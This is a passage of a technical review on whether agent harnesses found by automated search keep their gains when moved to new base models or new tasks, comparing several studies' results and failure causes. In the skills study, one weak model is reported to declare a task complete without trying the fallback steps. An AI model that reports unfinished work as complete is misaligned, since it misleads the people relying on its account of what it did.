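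## How much of a harness's gain survives a change of base model?

MoMHa's programs kept about three-quarters of their lead over a plain prompt when they moved from Claude Haiku 4.5 to 11 new models. Most harnesses lost far more of their lead in a larger test by Ursekar and colleagues at Scale AI, who ran 180 searches and tested each resulting harness, unchanged, with two new models.

### The largest test

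The five optimizer models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Kimi K3. Each worked inside three coding agents and ran three searches on each of four benchmarks: OfficeQA, Terminal-Bench, GAIA and BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent answers hard research questions from a fixed collection of documents. The optimizer model could rewrite almost any part of a small Python harness but never saw the test tasks.

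Ursekar and colleagues ran each final harness on the test tasks three times with the search model and three times with each new model. The comparison is unusually clean because only the model changes. The search also could not select harnesses for lucky results on the test tasks, which would have inflated the gain measured with the search model.

The next table averages the published normalised gains over the 15 combinations of optimizer model and coding agent.

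| Benchmark (test tasks) | Search model | Home gain | Gain with each new model | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (99) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.47 | GPT-5.4-mini 0.04, Grok-build-0.1 0.24 | 29% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (66) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.30 | GPT-5.4-mini 0.10, Grok-build-0.1 0.01 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench (36) | Grok-build-0.1 | 0.13 | GPT-5.4-mini 0.02, gpt-oss-120b 0.03 | 19% |

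Ursekar and colleagues report that every harness on these three benchmarks kept only part of its gain. Their tables give one average for the three harnesses from each combination, and all 45 averages are consistent with this when the two new models are taken together. On Terminal-Bench the transferred gain could easily be zero, because an average of 0.025 is at most 2.5 percentage points, or less than one of the 36 tasks.

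The share of a harness's gain that survives a change of base model depends on the task as well as on the original and new models. For harnesses found with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok kept half of the original gain on OfficeQA, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4-mini. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4-mini kept 33% and Grok only 4%.

Some of the loss probably comes from repairs that only the search model needed, such as the recovery of misplaced tool requests in the OfficeQA search described earlier.

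But even a harness with an obviously general repair can lose much of its gain. The seed harness for BrowseComp-Plus had a search tool that returned only the first 512 words of each document. One question asked for the title of a 1980s television episode, which appeared deep inside a fan blog. The tool returned the blog at least 25 times in each attempt, but the agent never opened it and guessed the wrong title. Opus 5, working inside Claude Code, changed the tool to also show the passage that best matched the query. The title then appeared in the results of the first search, and all three attempts succeeded.

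The three harnesses from this combination, one of which contains the repair, gained an average of 0.46 with DeepSeek, 0.25 with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15 with Grok, although any model should benefit from being given the right passage. The harness with the repair also added a new prompt, searches with several queries at once and a safeguard against running out of time. Ursekar and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which of them transferred.

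The table omits GAIA because its seed scores zero, so any working program looks like a gain. In 24 of the 356 tests with new models, the harness scored zero because the model's interface rejected its requests, for instance because they included an unsupported setting. Nearly all of these failures were on GAIA, where all nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's harnesses failed this way with Grok.

### Do better harnesses transfer better?

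Harnesses that produced larger gains on their original base model also tended to produce larger gains on other models. Opus 5 wrote the most successful harnesses. On OfficeQA, they kept 46% of their original gain, compared with 23% for harnesses written by the other four optimizer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, they kept 36%, compared with 9%.

Terminal-Bench fits this pattern less well. Opus 5's harnesses kept a slightly larger absolute gain there but a smaller share of their original gain, 15% compared with 21%. The harnesses it wrote inside OpenCode had the largest gain of all with their original model, 0.28, but averaged only 0.01 with the new models.

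Some of the gain that the better harnesses keep with a new base model may come from extra computation, such as more parallel attempts at each question. On OfficeQA, Opus 5's harnesses used between 1.1 and 2.6 million tokens per attempt, while GPT-5.6 Terra's used about half a million.

The ranking of the optimizer models held up much better than the gains did when the base model changed. Ursekar and colleagues could reliably tell which optimizer model was better in seven of the ten pairs using the search models alone. When they averaged the gains over the search model and both new models, the same optimizer model was better in all seven pairs, and they could also separate an eighth pair. A test with one search model can therefore show which optimizer model writes better harnesses, even though it overstates how much those harnesses will help other models.

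### Stronger seeds leave less to transfer

All 180 harnesses came from deliberately simple seeds. To see how much this mattered, Ursekar and colleagues repeated the Terminal-Bench and GAIA searches from stronger ones, with 45 searches per seed. The gains on GAIA fell steeply, as described earlier, and those on Terminal-Bench did the same:

| Terminal-Bench seed | Seed score | Average normalised gain | Gain in percentage points |
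|---|---|---|---|
| Non-working stub | 0% | 0.309 | 31 |
| Simple shell loop | 24.1% | 0.132 | 10 |
| A build of OpenCode | 38.0% | 0.019 | 1 |

Even the OpenCode seed was not a strong harness by current standards. It ran slowly and timed out in 45 of 111 attempts. The searches that started from it ended at about 39% on average, below the 60.7% that the standard version of OpenCode reaches.

The tests with new models covered only the harnesses developed from the original, simple seeds. When such a harness retains 20 or 30% of its gain, the full gain would therefore have been much smaller if the search had started from a better seed. If a search adds only one point to a good harness on the model used in the search, there is almost no gain to transfer.

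Some searches produced harnesses that beat the hand-made ones with the search model. On OfficeQA, the harnesses that Opus 5 wrote inside the coding agent mini-swe-agent averaged about 78% with that model, compared with 73.4% for the best of five hand-made harnesses. Ursekar and colleagues ran the hand-made harnesses only with the search models, so we don't know whether the lead would hold with GPT-5.4-mini or Grok.

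### Smaller tests of individual methods

Several other 2026 papers present a new search method and include a test of its harness with another model. Their results look better, but most of the gains are small compared with the noise.

*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a search with GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then tested the discovered harness on all 500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 70.0% of the 500 tasks with the seed harness and 73.8% with the discovered one. On the 450 tasks not used in the search, the gain was 8.8 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.4 points with Claude, so Claude kept 39% of the gain. Claude had less room to improve, and adjusting for this raises the share to 63%. Both models ran without extended reasoning, so the gain might differ in ordinary use.

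The method includes a rule meant to make harnesses general, which rejects any edit that mentions a particular task or test and prompts the optimizer model with the question, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" The rule does not cover whether the edit would help another model. Another part of the method may reduce transfer to other models, because the search chooses edits using GPT-5.4's reports of difficulties with the harness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested only the complete method with Claude, so the effect of these reports on transfer is unknown.

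*AutoSaddler* used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for a harness on GAIA2, a benchmark in which an agent handles everyday requests on a simulated smartphone. On 300 test tasks, the harness raised Opus's score by 9 points, from 53.0% to 62.0%. It raised the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points, which is 62% of the gain with Opus. However, a second search with Opus reached only 58.6%, 3.4 points below the first. That difference is as large as the one between the first harness's gains with Opus and with Haiku.

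Unlike most of these methods, AutoSaddler starts from the benchmark's default agent, a working harness not written for the experiment, so its gain with Haiku is more interesting than a similar gain over a bare shell would be.

*MemoHarness* covers the most models. The researchers searched for a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex, then ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5, GLM-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and all six improved. The paper's mean gain of 9.8 points includes the search model. The six new models gained 10.0 points on average, or 7.4 without the outlier, GLM-5.

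The baseline for the new models' gains is also unclear. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the "base" score is the same as the score for Codex, a strong hand-made harness. The paper does not define the base for the other six models.

The next table shows these gains with rough 95% margins of error, calculated with the same rule of thumb as before and assuming one attempt per task. Repeated runs would narrow the margins somewhat.

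| Study | New model | Test tasks | Home gain | Transferred gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarnessCompass* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 450 | 8.8 | 3.4 | ±4 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 300 | 9.0 | 5.6 | up to ±6 |
| *MemoHarness* | six models | apparently 18 | 8.4 | 3.8 to 23.3 | ±22 to 23 for each model |

Only GLM-5's gain exceeds its margin, and only slightly. All six models in *MemoHarness* improved, which is some evidence that the harness helps, since this would be unlikely if it did nothing. But all six apparently attempted the same 18 tasks. If the harness happens to suit those tasks, every model would benefit, and the result would be weak evidence of gains on other command-line work.

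### Harnesses made without a search model

Two methods never score a harness by running a model on benchmark tasks, so their searches cannot favour a harness for correcting one model's habits on those tasks.

In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent repeatedly rewrites its own code. It was given records of its earlier rewrites, including its reasoning, its commands and their results, but no benchmark tasks or scores. Yang, Kong and Jo ran one search with GPT-5.6 Sol and another with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After ten rounds, each search had produced two agents, one from a line instructed to add missing abilities and one from a line instructed to get better at changing course when a plan failed.

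All four agents then ran on two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Neither model was used in the searches, so both are new even to the agents found with a model from the same family. The table gives success rates in percent, with a slash between the two agents from each search.

| Base model | Seed | Agents found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents found with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
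|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 77.5 / 75.0 | 79.2 / 76.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7 | 83.3 / 85.0 | 86.7 / 86.7 |

Moving an agent to the other model family gave gains of 1.6 to 4.2 points, or two to five tasks. The margin of error is about 7 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance.

The agents found with DeepSeek did better with both models, including Luna. If matching the harness to the model family mattered most, Luna should have done best with the agents found by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the differences are only a few tasks, and the two searches had different instructions. The instructions for the DeepSeek search were to improve behaviour on ordinary tasks and provide tools that a model could call reliably, while those for the GPT search put more weight on becoming better at improving agents.

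Some of the improvement might transfer because searches using different models added the same editing features. Yang, Kong and Jo adapted their seed agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, including its crude file editor. Within three rounds, all four lines had added the same text-replacement and line-viewing features that the Darwin Gödel Machine's own search had added. When run with the cheaper model from their own family, the final agents used text replacement on at least 96% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. However, the original editor seems to have limited these newer models much less than it limited Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored only 20% with it on a similar set of tasks.

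SelfSearch also includes a rare comparison with a strong hand-made harness. One of the agents found with V4 Pro solved 73 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 when run with DeepSeek V4 Flash, matching Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison with the same model. The search cost $4.03. V4 Flash is closely related to the model that wrote the agent, so this is only a mild test of transfer, but the result is useful to anyone choosing a harness for V4 Flash.

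The second method produces only a short text. In *Code-to-Harness*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied how to find the lowest value of an unknown function with eight inputs, using only 20 evaluations. An agent wrote a series of optimisation programs and kept whichever did best on fresh practice functions. It then condensed the winning program and its notes into 197 words of advice, such as to vary different inputs in turn and use the results to predict where the function falls. Wu and colleagues call this text a harness, but by this report's definitions it is a prompt.

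The measure of success is regret, the gap between the lowest value found and the true minimum. On bowl-shaped functions like those used for practice, the text cut Gemini Flash's average regret from 69.5 to 36.0 and the smaller Flash-Lite's from 116.2 to 48.5. It also cut the regret of Claude Sonnet, a model from another company, by 43% and 49% on two families of functions. Regret fell in all six combinations of model and function family, and five of the reductions were clearly larger than chance.

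The text did not help Flash-Lite when the model could run code and reason without a limit. Its regret was 29.0 without the text and 31.5 with it, a difference well within the noise. Flash-Lite was already alternating between testing nearby points and moving towards better ones. Yet the text reduced Flash's regret from 54.2 to 16.1 with the same tools. The benefit depends on whether a model already does what the text advises, which can't be inferred from its tools alone.

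Advice of this kind does not always transfer. A handwritten checklist helped Flash about as much as the discovered text did, but it raised Flash-Lite's regret from 85.9 to 142.4. The discovered text lowered that regret from 85.9 to 56.3. The discovered text may have transferred better because the search selected programs, not wording, and so never tuned the text to a particular model. This is only a guess, since the comparison includes just one checklist.

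Wu and colleagues also tested the program the text came from. Its average regret was 17.1, compared with 32.9 for Flash following the text on the same functions. Someone who has the program could run it instead, so the text is mainly useful when a language model has to choose the points itself.

### How every model can improve while most of the gain is lost

The smaller studies emphasise that their harnesses helped every new model, while Ursekar and colleagues emphasise how much of the gain disappeared. Both can be true of the same harness, because a transferred gain can be above zero but smaller than the gain on the original model. Claude's 3.4-point gain in *HarnessCompass*, taken at face value, is an example.

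Ursekar and colleagues' results are also consistent with the more optimistic summary. Averaged over all the harnesses, both new models improved on each of the three benchmarks that had a working seed. But of the 90 average changes, each for one combination of optimizer model and coding agent with one new model, 11 were drops of at least 0.01. Seven of those drops came from running BrowseComp-Plus harnesses with Grok.

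The retained shares still differ a lot: 18 to 29% in the large test, 39% in *HarnessCompass* and 62% in *AutoSaddler*. One reason is that the large test includes harnesses from both weak and strong optimizer models, whereas a paper about a method normally tests its best harness. Considering only Opus 5's harnesses, the retained share on OfficeQA was 46%, much closer to the results of the smaller studies. Home gains were also larger in the large test, at least on OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. If two searches find the same general improvements but one also adds many repairs for its own model, that search will have a higher home gain and a lower retained share.

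The results may also depend on who ran the tests. In every study here except the large one, by Ursekar and colleagues, researchers tested a method they had developed themselves. That doesn't make their results wrong, but they have less reason to publish a transfer test that fails. Ursekar and colleagues were comparing optimizer models, so a low retained share did not count against a method they were promoting.

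Comparing against the seeds also favours the discovered harnesses, because some seeds are much weaker than anything a developer would use. The seed in *HarnessCompass* has a single shell tool, and the one in *SelfSearch* has the Darwin Gödel Machine's crude editor.

Comparisons with harnesses built for the new model are rarer still. *SelfSearch* comes closest, by running agents from both model families with both cheaper models. The missing comparison need not take much compute, since the search in *HarnessCompass* took five rounds on 50 tasks. Repeating that search with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would show whether the 3.4-point gain is most of what the model could have gained from its own harness or only a small part.

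## When does a harness built for another model fail or do harm?

*Reinforcement Building* tests two models, each with a harness built for another model and with one built for it. The harness built for another model helped one a great deal and made the other clearly worse. Both did better with the harness built for them.

### Borrowed and purpose-built harnesses on SEC-bench

Each of the 200 SEC-bench test tasks is a known vulnerability in a real software project. The agent receives the code and an input that triggers the fault. A patch succeeds if the project still builds and the input no longer triggers the fault. The seed harness is a single agent with a shell and some repair instructions.

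In each round of a build, the search model attempts 24 training vulnerabilities twice each. An optimizer model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, reads the attempts and writes two alternative plans of up to six edits. The current harness and both edited harnesses then run on a separate set of tasks. The better edited harness replaces the current one only if it also wins on fresh runs.

The table shows changes in success rate relative to the seed harness, in percentage points. The last two columns are for harnesses that two different optimizer models built for the model in that row.

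| Model running the harness | Harness built for | Change with borrowed harness | Own harness, written by Opus 5.5 | Own harness, written by Muse-Glimmer-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +24.5 | +32.2 | +26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | −12.2 | +32.2 | +3.8 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Gemma-4-31B | −3.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0 | not reported | not reported |

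With 200 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error is about 7 points. The harm to GPT-OSS-120B is therefore probably real, while the 3-point drop for Nemotron-3.5 could easily be noise.

The paper concludes that each model gained most from its own harness. For Gemma-4-31B, however, the main comparison changes both the model the harness was built for and the optimizer model that wrote it. Opus 5.5 wrote Gemma's own harness, while the only reported build for Muse-Glimmer used Muse-Glimmer as the optimizer. When Muse-Glimmer wrote a harness for Gemma instead, the gain was 26.7 points, only 2.2 more than with the borrowed harness. Most of the 7.7-point advantage may therefore come from the better optimizer rather than a better fit to Gemma. The result for GPT-OSS-120B is more robust, because even the harness that Muse-Glimmer wrote for it did 16 points better than the borrowed one.

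Muse-Glimmer gained nothing from its own harness, solving 87.5% of the tasks both before and after the build, so the retained share is undefined. Yet the same harness raised Gemma's score by 24.5 points. A search that finds no improvement for a strong model can still produce a harness that helps a weaker one.

### Why a good harness can hurt

*Reinforcement Building* argues that these failures occur because a harness compensates for one model's weaknesses, and other models have different ones. For example, with the seed harness, 37% of Gemma-4-31B's attempts ended in loops of repeated commands, while the smaller Gemma-4-E4B gave up early, after a median of 16 steps, usually with a wrong patch or none.

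Their harnesses address these different problems. The one for Gemma-4-31B interrupts the agent after three repeated commands, lets it restart with a note to itself, and requires a comment with the current hypothesis before every command. The one for Gemma-4-E4B adds tools for viewing code, editing it and checking a fix, and prevents the agent from finishing until the check succeeds. The paper infers that a harness suited to one of these models is unlikely to suit the other, but reports no test of either harness on the other model.

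This kind of mismatch explains why a borrowed harness might not help, but not why it would do harm. GPT-OSS-120B kept damaging source files with multi-line shell edits until its own harness gave it a patch tool with the format it expected. Neither the borrowed harness nor the seed harness has such a tool, so its absence cannot explain why the model scored 12.2 points lower with the borrowed one. Something in the borrowed harness must have interfered with what the model already did well, perhaps an unfamiliar tool or an instruction that cut its work short. The paper does not analyse these failed attempts.

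According to the paper, the borrowed harness gave Gemma, a weaker model, general repair procedures that it lacked. But GPT-OSS-120B, which scored about 60% with the seed harness, was also far weaker than Muse-Glimmer on this benchmark, so relative strength does not predict which model will benefit.

Changing one part of a harness can also make the other parts less useful. Removing the editing tool from Gemma-4-E4B's harness lowered the score by 20.2 points, removing the viewing tool by 18.2, and removing the memory notes by 17.8. Restoring the original instructions lowered it by 35.5 points, nearly all of the harness's 36.1-point gain. These losses add up to far more than the gain because the parts depend on one another. A new model that uses one tool badly may therefore lose much more than that tool contributes on its own.

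### Which models can use an improved harness?

A model can also fail to benefit from a harness because it does not follow it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately measure two abilities that a single score combines. Harness-updating is the ability to write useful changes to a harness, measured as the average gain when three fixed agents use one optimizer model's changes. Harness-benefit is the ability to benefit from such changes, measured as a model's largest gain across three optimizer models.

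Each pairing of an agent and an optimizer model develops its own harness, so this is not a transfer test. The optimizer model mainly writes "skills", procedures that the agent can load when a task calls for them. The agent attempts each task before the optimizer model learns from it, so early tasks run with a harness that has hardly changed.

The next table shows SWE-bench Verified results and the normalised gain calculated from them. The last two columns come from a different benchmark, SkillsBench, and show how often the model loaded at least one skill and how often it then followed the skill's advice.

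| Model | Start (%) | Largest gain (points) | Normalised gain | Loaded a skill | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.05 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 0.24 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 0.21 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 0.07 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 0.10 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 0.10 | 96% | 76% |

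The mid-strength models gained the most. Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a lack of room to improve, but the mid-strength models also closed a larger share of the gap to a perfect score than the strongest models did. The weakest model hardly improved, although it had the most room to.

The logs suggest two reasons for this. Qwen3-32B sometimes chose the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger command, which the harness rejected. In another task, it loaded a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook. The skill listed alternatives to try if the first speech program failed. That program failed, and the model eventually declared the task complete without trying the alternatives.

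Taking the best of three results tends to overstate the benefit, because the highest score may be partly luck. Haiku's three scores on SWE-bench Verified were 65.0%, 68.4% and 65.4%, and its average gain was only 0.3 points. The pattern is also less clear on SkillsBench itself, where Qwen3-32B and Opus 4.6 each gained 5.8 points (five tasks).

Weak models can also gain a lot from a harness. In *Reinforcement Building*, Gemma-4-E4B rose from 4.8% to 40.8% with a harness that gave it reliable tools and a simple condition for finishing, instead of procedures that it had to load on its own. Putting the important steps into code may therefore make a harness work better with weak models.

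The two papers' results also differ on how much the optimizer model matters. In Lin and colleagues' paper, the average gains from the best and worst optimizer models differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. In *Reinforcement Building*, GPT-OSS-120B gained 32.2 points when Opus 5.5 wrote the harness and 3.8 when Muse-Glimmer did. This may be because of what the optimizer models could change, since a small model can write a sensible page of advice, but building and debugging a new tool is harder. Also, two of the three agents in Lin and colleagues' average were strong Claude models that gained little from any optimizer model.

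### Do harness advantages last when stronger models arrive?

Comparisons of hand-made harnesses can show whether the choice of harness matters less as models improve. They are not evidence of how long a discovered design stays useful, because no search adapted these harnesses to a particular model.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran three harnesses with five models on GAIA's first two difficulty levels. The first is a plain loop that alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third writes a complete plan, then carries it out. The table gives the difference between each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses, in percentage points.

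| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, the prediction held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% with its worst harness and 84% with its best. The model's family mattered more than its strength. On Level 2, the harness with a planner, actor and rater beat the plain loop by 19 to 28 points with the three Claude models, but by only 6 points with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.5, both within the margin of error.

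A harness that worked well with one model could work poorly with another. On Level 1, the harness that plans first scored about 84% with Gemini and 85% with GPT-5.5. With Haiku it scored 22.6%, about 23 points below Haiku's best harness.

Starace's plain loop had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so the gaps partly reflect the difference in tools. The table also leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting these as wrong answers reduces the Level 2 gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus to 20, 10 and 14 points. All models ran without extended reasoning, which might have replaced some of the planning. The finding about model families rests on one model each from Google and OpenAI.

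Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found similar interactions in a larger set of results, taken from the public leaderboard described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). The leaderboard compares the same models in different hand-made harnesses and records the cost. On GAIA, switching from a general harness to a specialised research agent made some models more accurate and others less accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, a harness that debugs its own programs made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. Whether a harness helps all models may therefore depend on the task. Debugging against real error messages could help almost any model that writes code.

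An old harness can also hide what a new model can do. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% with the benchmark's own harness, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. With Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%, according to the page *Claude Code*. After also correcting some grading errors, the organisers declared the benchmark solved, according to their page *CORE-Bench Hard*.

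Harnesses do not always differ this much in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Each harness also had characteristic failures that occurred with both models. Changing the model may therefore make a particular harness a poor choice on cost, even if accuracy stays almost the same.

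### Removing parts that newer models do not need

Engineers at AI companies report that parts of their own harnesses have become outdated. One Anthropic engineer describes a harness for building whole applications that periodically stopped the agent and started a fresh one with a written handover. The resets were there because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it seemed to be running out of room in its prompt. Opus 4.5 no longer did so, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets "had become dead weight".

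With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and ran the separate agent that tested the application at the end instead of after every stage. This agent still caught missing features in difficult projects, but was an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could reliably do alone. The engineer kept the planning agent because the model built simpler applications without it.

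To find the outdated parts, the engineer first cut the harness back radically, but could not match its earlier results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better, and the same method would suit a discovered harness.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. The extra detail can restrict the approaches the newer model considers or make its answers mechanical. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by 10 to 15% and cut token use by 41 to 66% in OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5.6.

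These reports fit Hu and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models do better with simpler feedback. But they are accounts of engineering practice with few published measurements, and they mostly describe wasted effort rather than lower success rates. The Anthropic engineer expects useful new designs to appear for harder tasks even as older parts become unnecessary.

### Models trained with a particular harness

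A model's developer may have trained it inside a particular harness before any search begins. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. If every attempt uses the same harness, the model can learn that harness's conventions along with the task.

According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model may produce tool requests that another harness cannot read, depend on the order in which the harness presents earlier messages, or rely on the harness to prompt it to reflect or stop. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers varied the harness during training to prevent these problems.

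*LEGO-RL* (2026) later compared a version of KAT-Coder with the model its developers had trained it from. On SWE-bench Verified, KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher than that model in Claude Code, the harness its developers had used for their reported results, and 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. The difference fits the idea that training gains can depend on the harness, but it is small enough to be noise, and the paper does not identify a cause.

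Other evidence suggests that training need not tie a model to one harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities transferred well across eight configurations from six harness families, including Claude Code and Codex. A model trained this way should be more likely to work well in a harness built for another model.

Training a model and its harness together may make the model more dependent on that harness. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changed a coding agent's harness while reinforcement learning changed the model. Afterwards, the model kept the benefit of the written skills when they were removed, but it still needed the new tools and automatic checks for its full performance. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may gain from developing Claude and Claude Code together, which would make both harder to replace separately. Their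 data cannot show whether this explains Claude Code's strong results.

### Reusing, searching again or adapting during the task

A new search can be cheap. In *Reinforcement Building*, the optimizer model worked for 85 minutes and cost about $22 for Gemma-4-31B, and 98 minutes and about $27 for Gemma-4-E4B. These figures exclude the cost of running the Gemma models, which made 190 and 525 training attempts respectively, and the cost of testing each candidate, which requires many more runs. The total is still likely to be far below the $22,000 cost of a Darwin Gödel Machine search on SWE-bench.

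*Self-Harness* (2026) also supports running a new search. It ran separate searches for three models on three benchmarks, and all nine harnesses improved on tasks that the search had not used to diagnose failures. However, the search did use those tasks to reject edits that lowered the score, so the gains are not fully independent of the search.

But a new search needs tasks with reliable grading, which many users do not have. It may also find nothing, as it did for Muse-Glimmer. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the searches that started from a strong harness gained very little.

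A third option is to let the agent adapt while it works. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell. It adds instructions for writing new tools and, after every step, a reminder to consider whether a tool would help. In one task, the agent wrote a program to display library catalogue records in a readable form. The model writes each tool for the problem it is working on, so the tools suit both the model and the task.

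On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rates of four models:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | $0.28 to $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 | $0.56 to $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | $0.46 to $0.48 |

Each gain is close to the margin of error of about 4 points, but it is encouraging that the gains are consistent across models. Xia and colleagues also report a score of 65.0% on the 60 tasks where the rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 53.3%. The difference is only seven tasks, and the two agents started from different harnesses, so this is weak evidence that adapting during the task works better than a search.

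Live-SWE-agent can also do harm. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 44% to 14%, far more than noise would explain. The model did not understand why it should create tools and often got stuck in a loop. The instructions to create tools are a fixed part of the harness, and they work only if the model can follow them. Live-SWE-agent also discards its tools after each task, so it may have to write another file editor for the next task.

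For a user who already has a discovered harness, the first step is to run it on the new model alongside a plain harness and a good hand-made one. With one attempt at each of 70 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points, just enough to detect a drop as large as GPT-OSS-120B's. If the old harness does no better than the plain one, there is little reason to keep it. If it helps, a new search is worthwhile mainly when many people will use the agent and reliable test tasks are available. Without such tasks, a maintained hand-made harness is safer, and adapting during the task is worth trying with a strong model.

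## Do discovered designs help on other kinds of task?

A harness can also fail with its original model if the tasks change. In the first tests of this, agents that Hu and colleagues found using maths problems helped with reading comprehension but not with science questions. Kim and colleagues report a later failure that can be partly traced to the harness's code.

### A rule that fits only the original datasets

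Kim and colleagues searched for one text-classification harness with GPT-OSS-20B, using the datasets of symptoms, criminal charges and chemical reactions described earlier. The seed harness shows the model a new random selection of labelled examples with each question. The discovered harness stores labelled examples and retrieves those relevant to the question. With one attempt per question, it averaged 10.4 points higher than the seed on those three datasets.

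They then ran it unchanged on FiNER (financial terms), GoEmotions (emotions in online comments) and Banking77 (bank customers' queries), with 200 labelled examples from each. With one attempt, it was slightly ahead of the seed on FiNER and GoEmotions, but not on Banking77. With two attempts, it was behind the seed on FiNER and GoEmotions. The table shows the difference from the seed, in percentage points, by number of attempts.

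| Dataset | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | −2.7 | −3.3 | −6.0 |
| GoEmotions | −3.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| Banking77 | −10.4 | −11.0 | −11.3 |

The harness picks one of three prompts according to the labels in the examples:

- If the labels average more than 40 characters, it uses a prompt for long answers.
- If there are at least 30 labels and they are shorter than that, it uses a prompt that lists them and allows several answers, separated by semicolons.
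- Otherwise, it uses a plain classification prompt.

These rules probably give each original dataset its own prompt. The answers for chemical reactions are long strings of symbols, LawBench has a long list of criminal charges, and the medical dataset has only 22 diseases. Allowing several answers makes sense for LawBench, because a defendant can face more than one charge.

Banking77 has 77 short labels, so it gets the LawBench prompt, even though each query has exactly one correct label. When a customer wrote, "I need a new card and I live in the United States," the model answered with both `order_physical_card` and `country_support`. Only `country_support` was correct, so the grader marked the attempt wrong. A long list of short labels was a good sign in the original datasets that several answers might be correct, but this doesn't hold in general.

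This can explain only the Banking77 result, though Kim and colleagues say it explains the results on the new datasets. Judging by their figures for random guessing, their test uses 12 labels for FiNER and 28 for GoEmotions, too few for either to get the prompt that allows several answers. They also don't report how many Banking77 errors contained two answers, or what happens when the prompt is corrected.

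The losses on FiNER and GoEmotions may instead arise because the discovered harness varies its prompts less than the seed does. Both harnesses run the model at a setting that makes its replies nearly repeatable, so different answers come mainly from different prompts. The seed draws new examples for every attempt, while the discovered harness keeps retrieving the examples closest to the question from the same pool. This probably gives it fewer chances to find a correct answer in 64 attempts. The explanation would fit the table, where the gaps on these two datasets roughly double between 4 and 64 attempts while the gap on Banking77 hardly changes.

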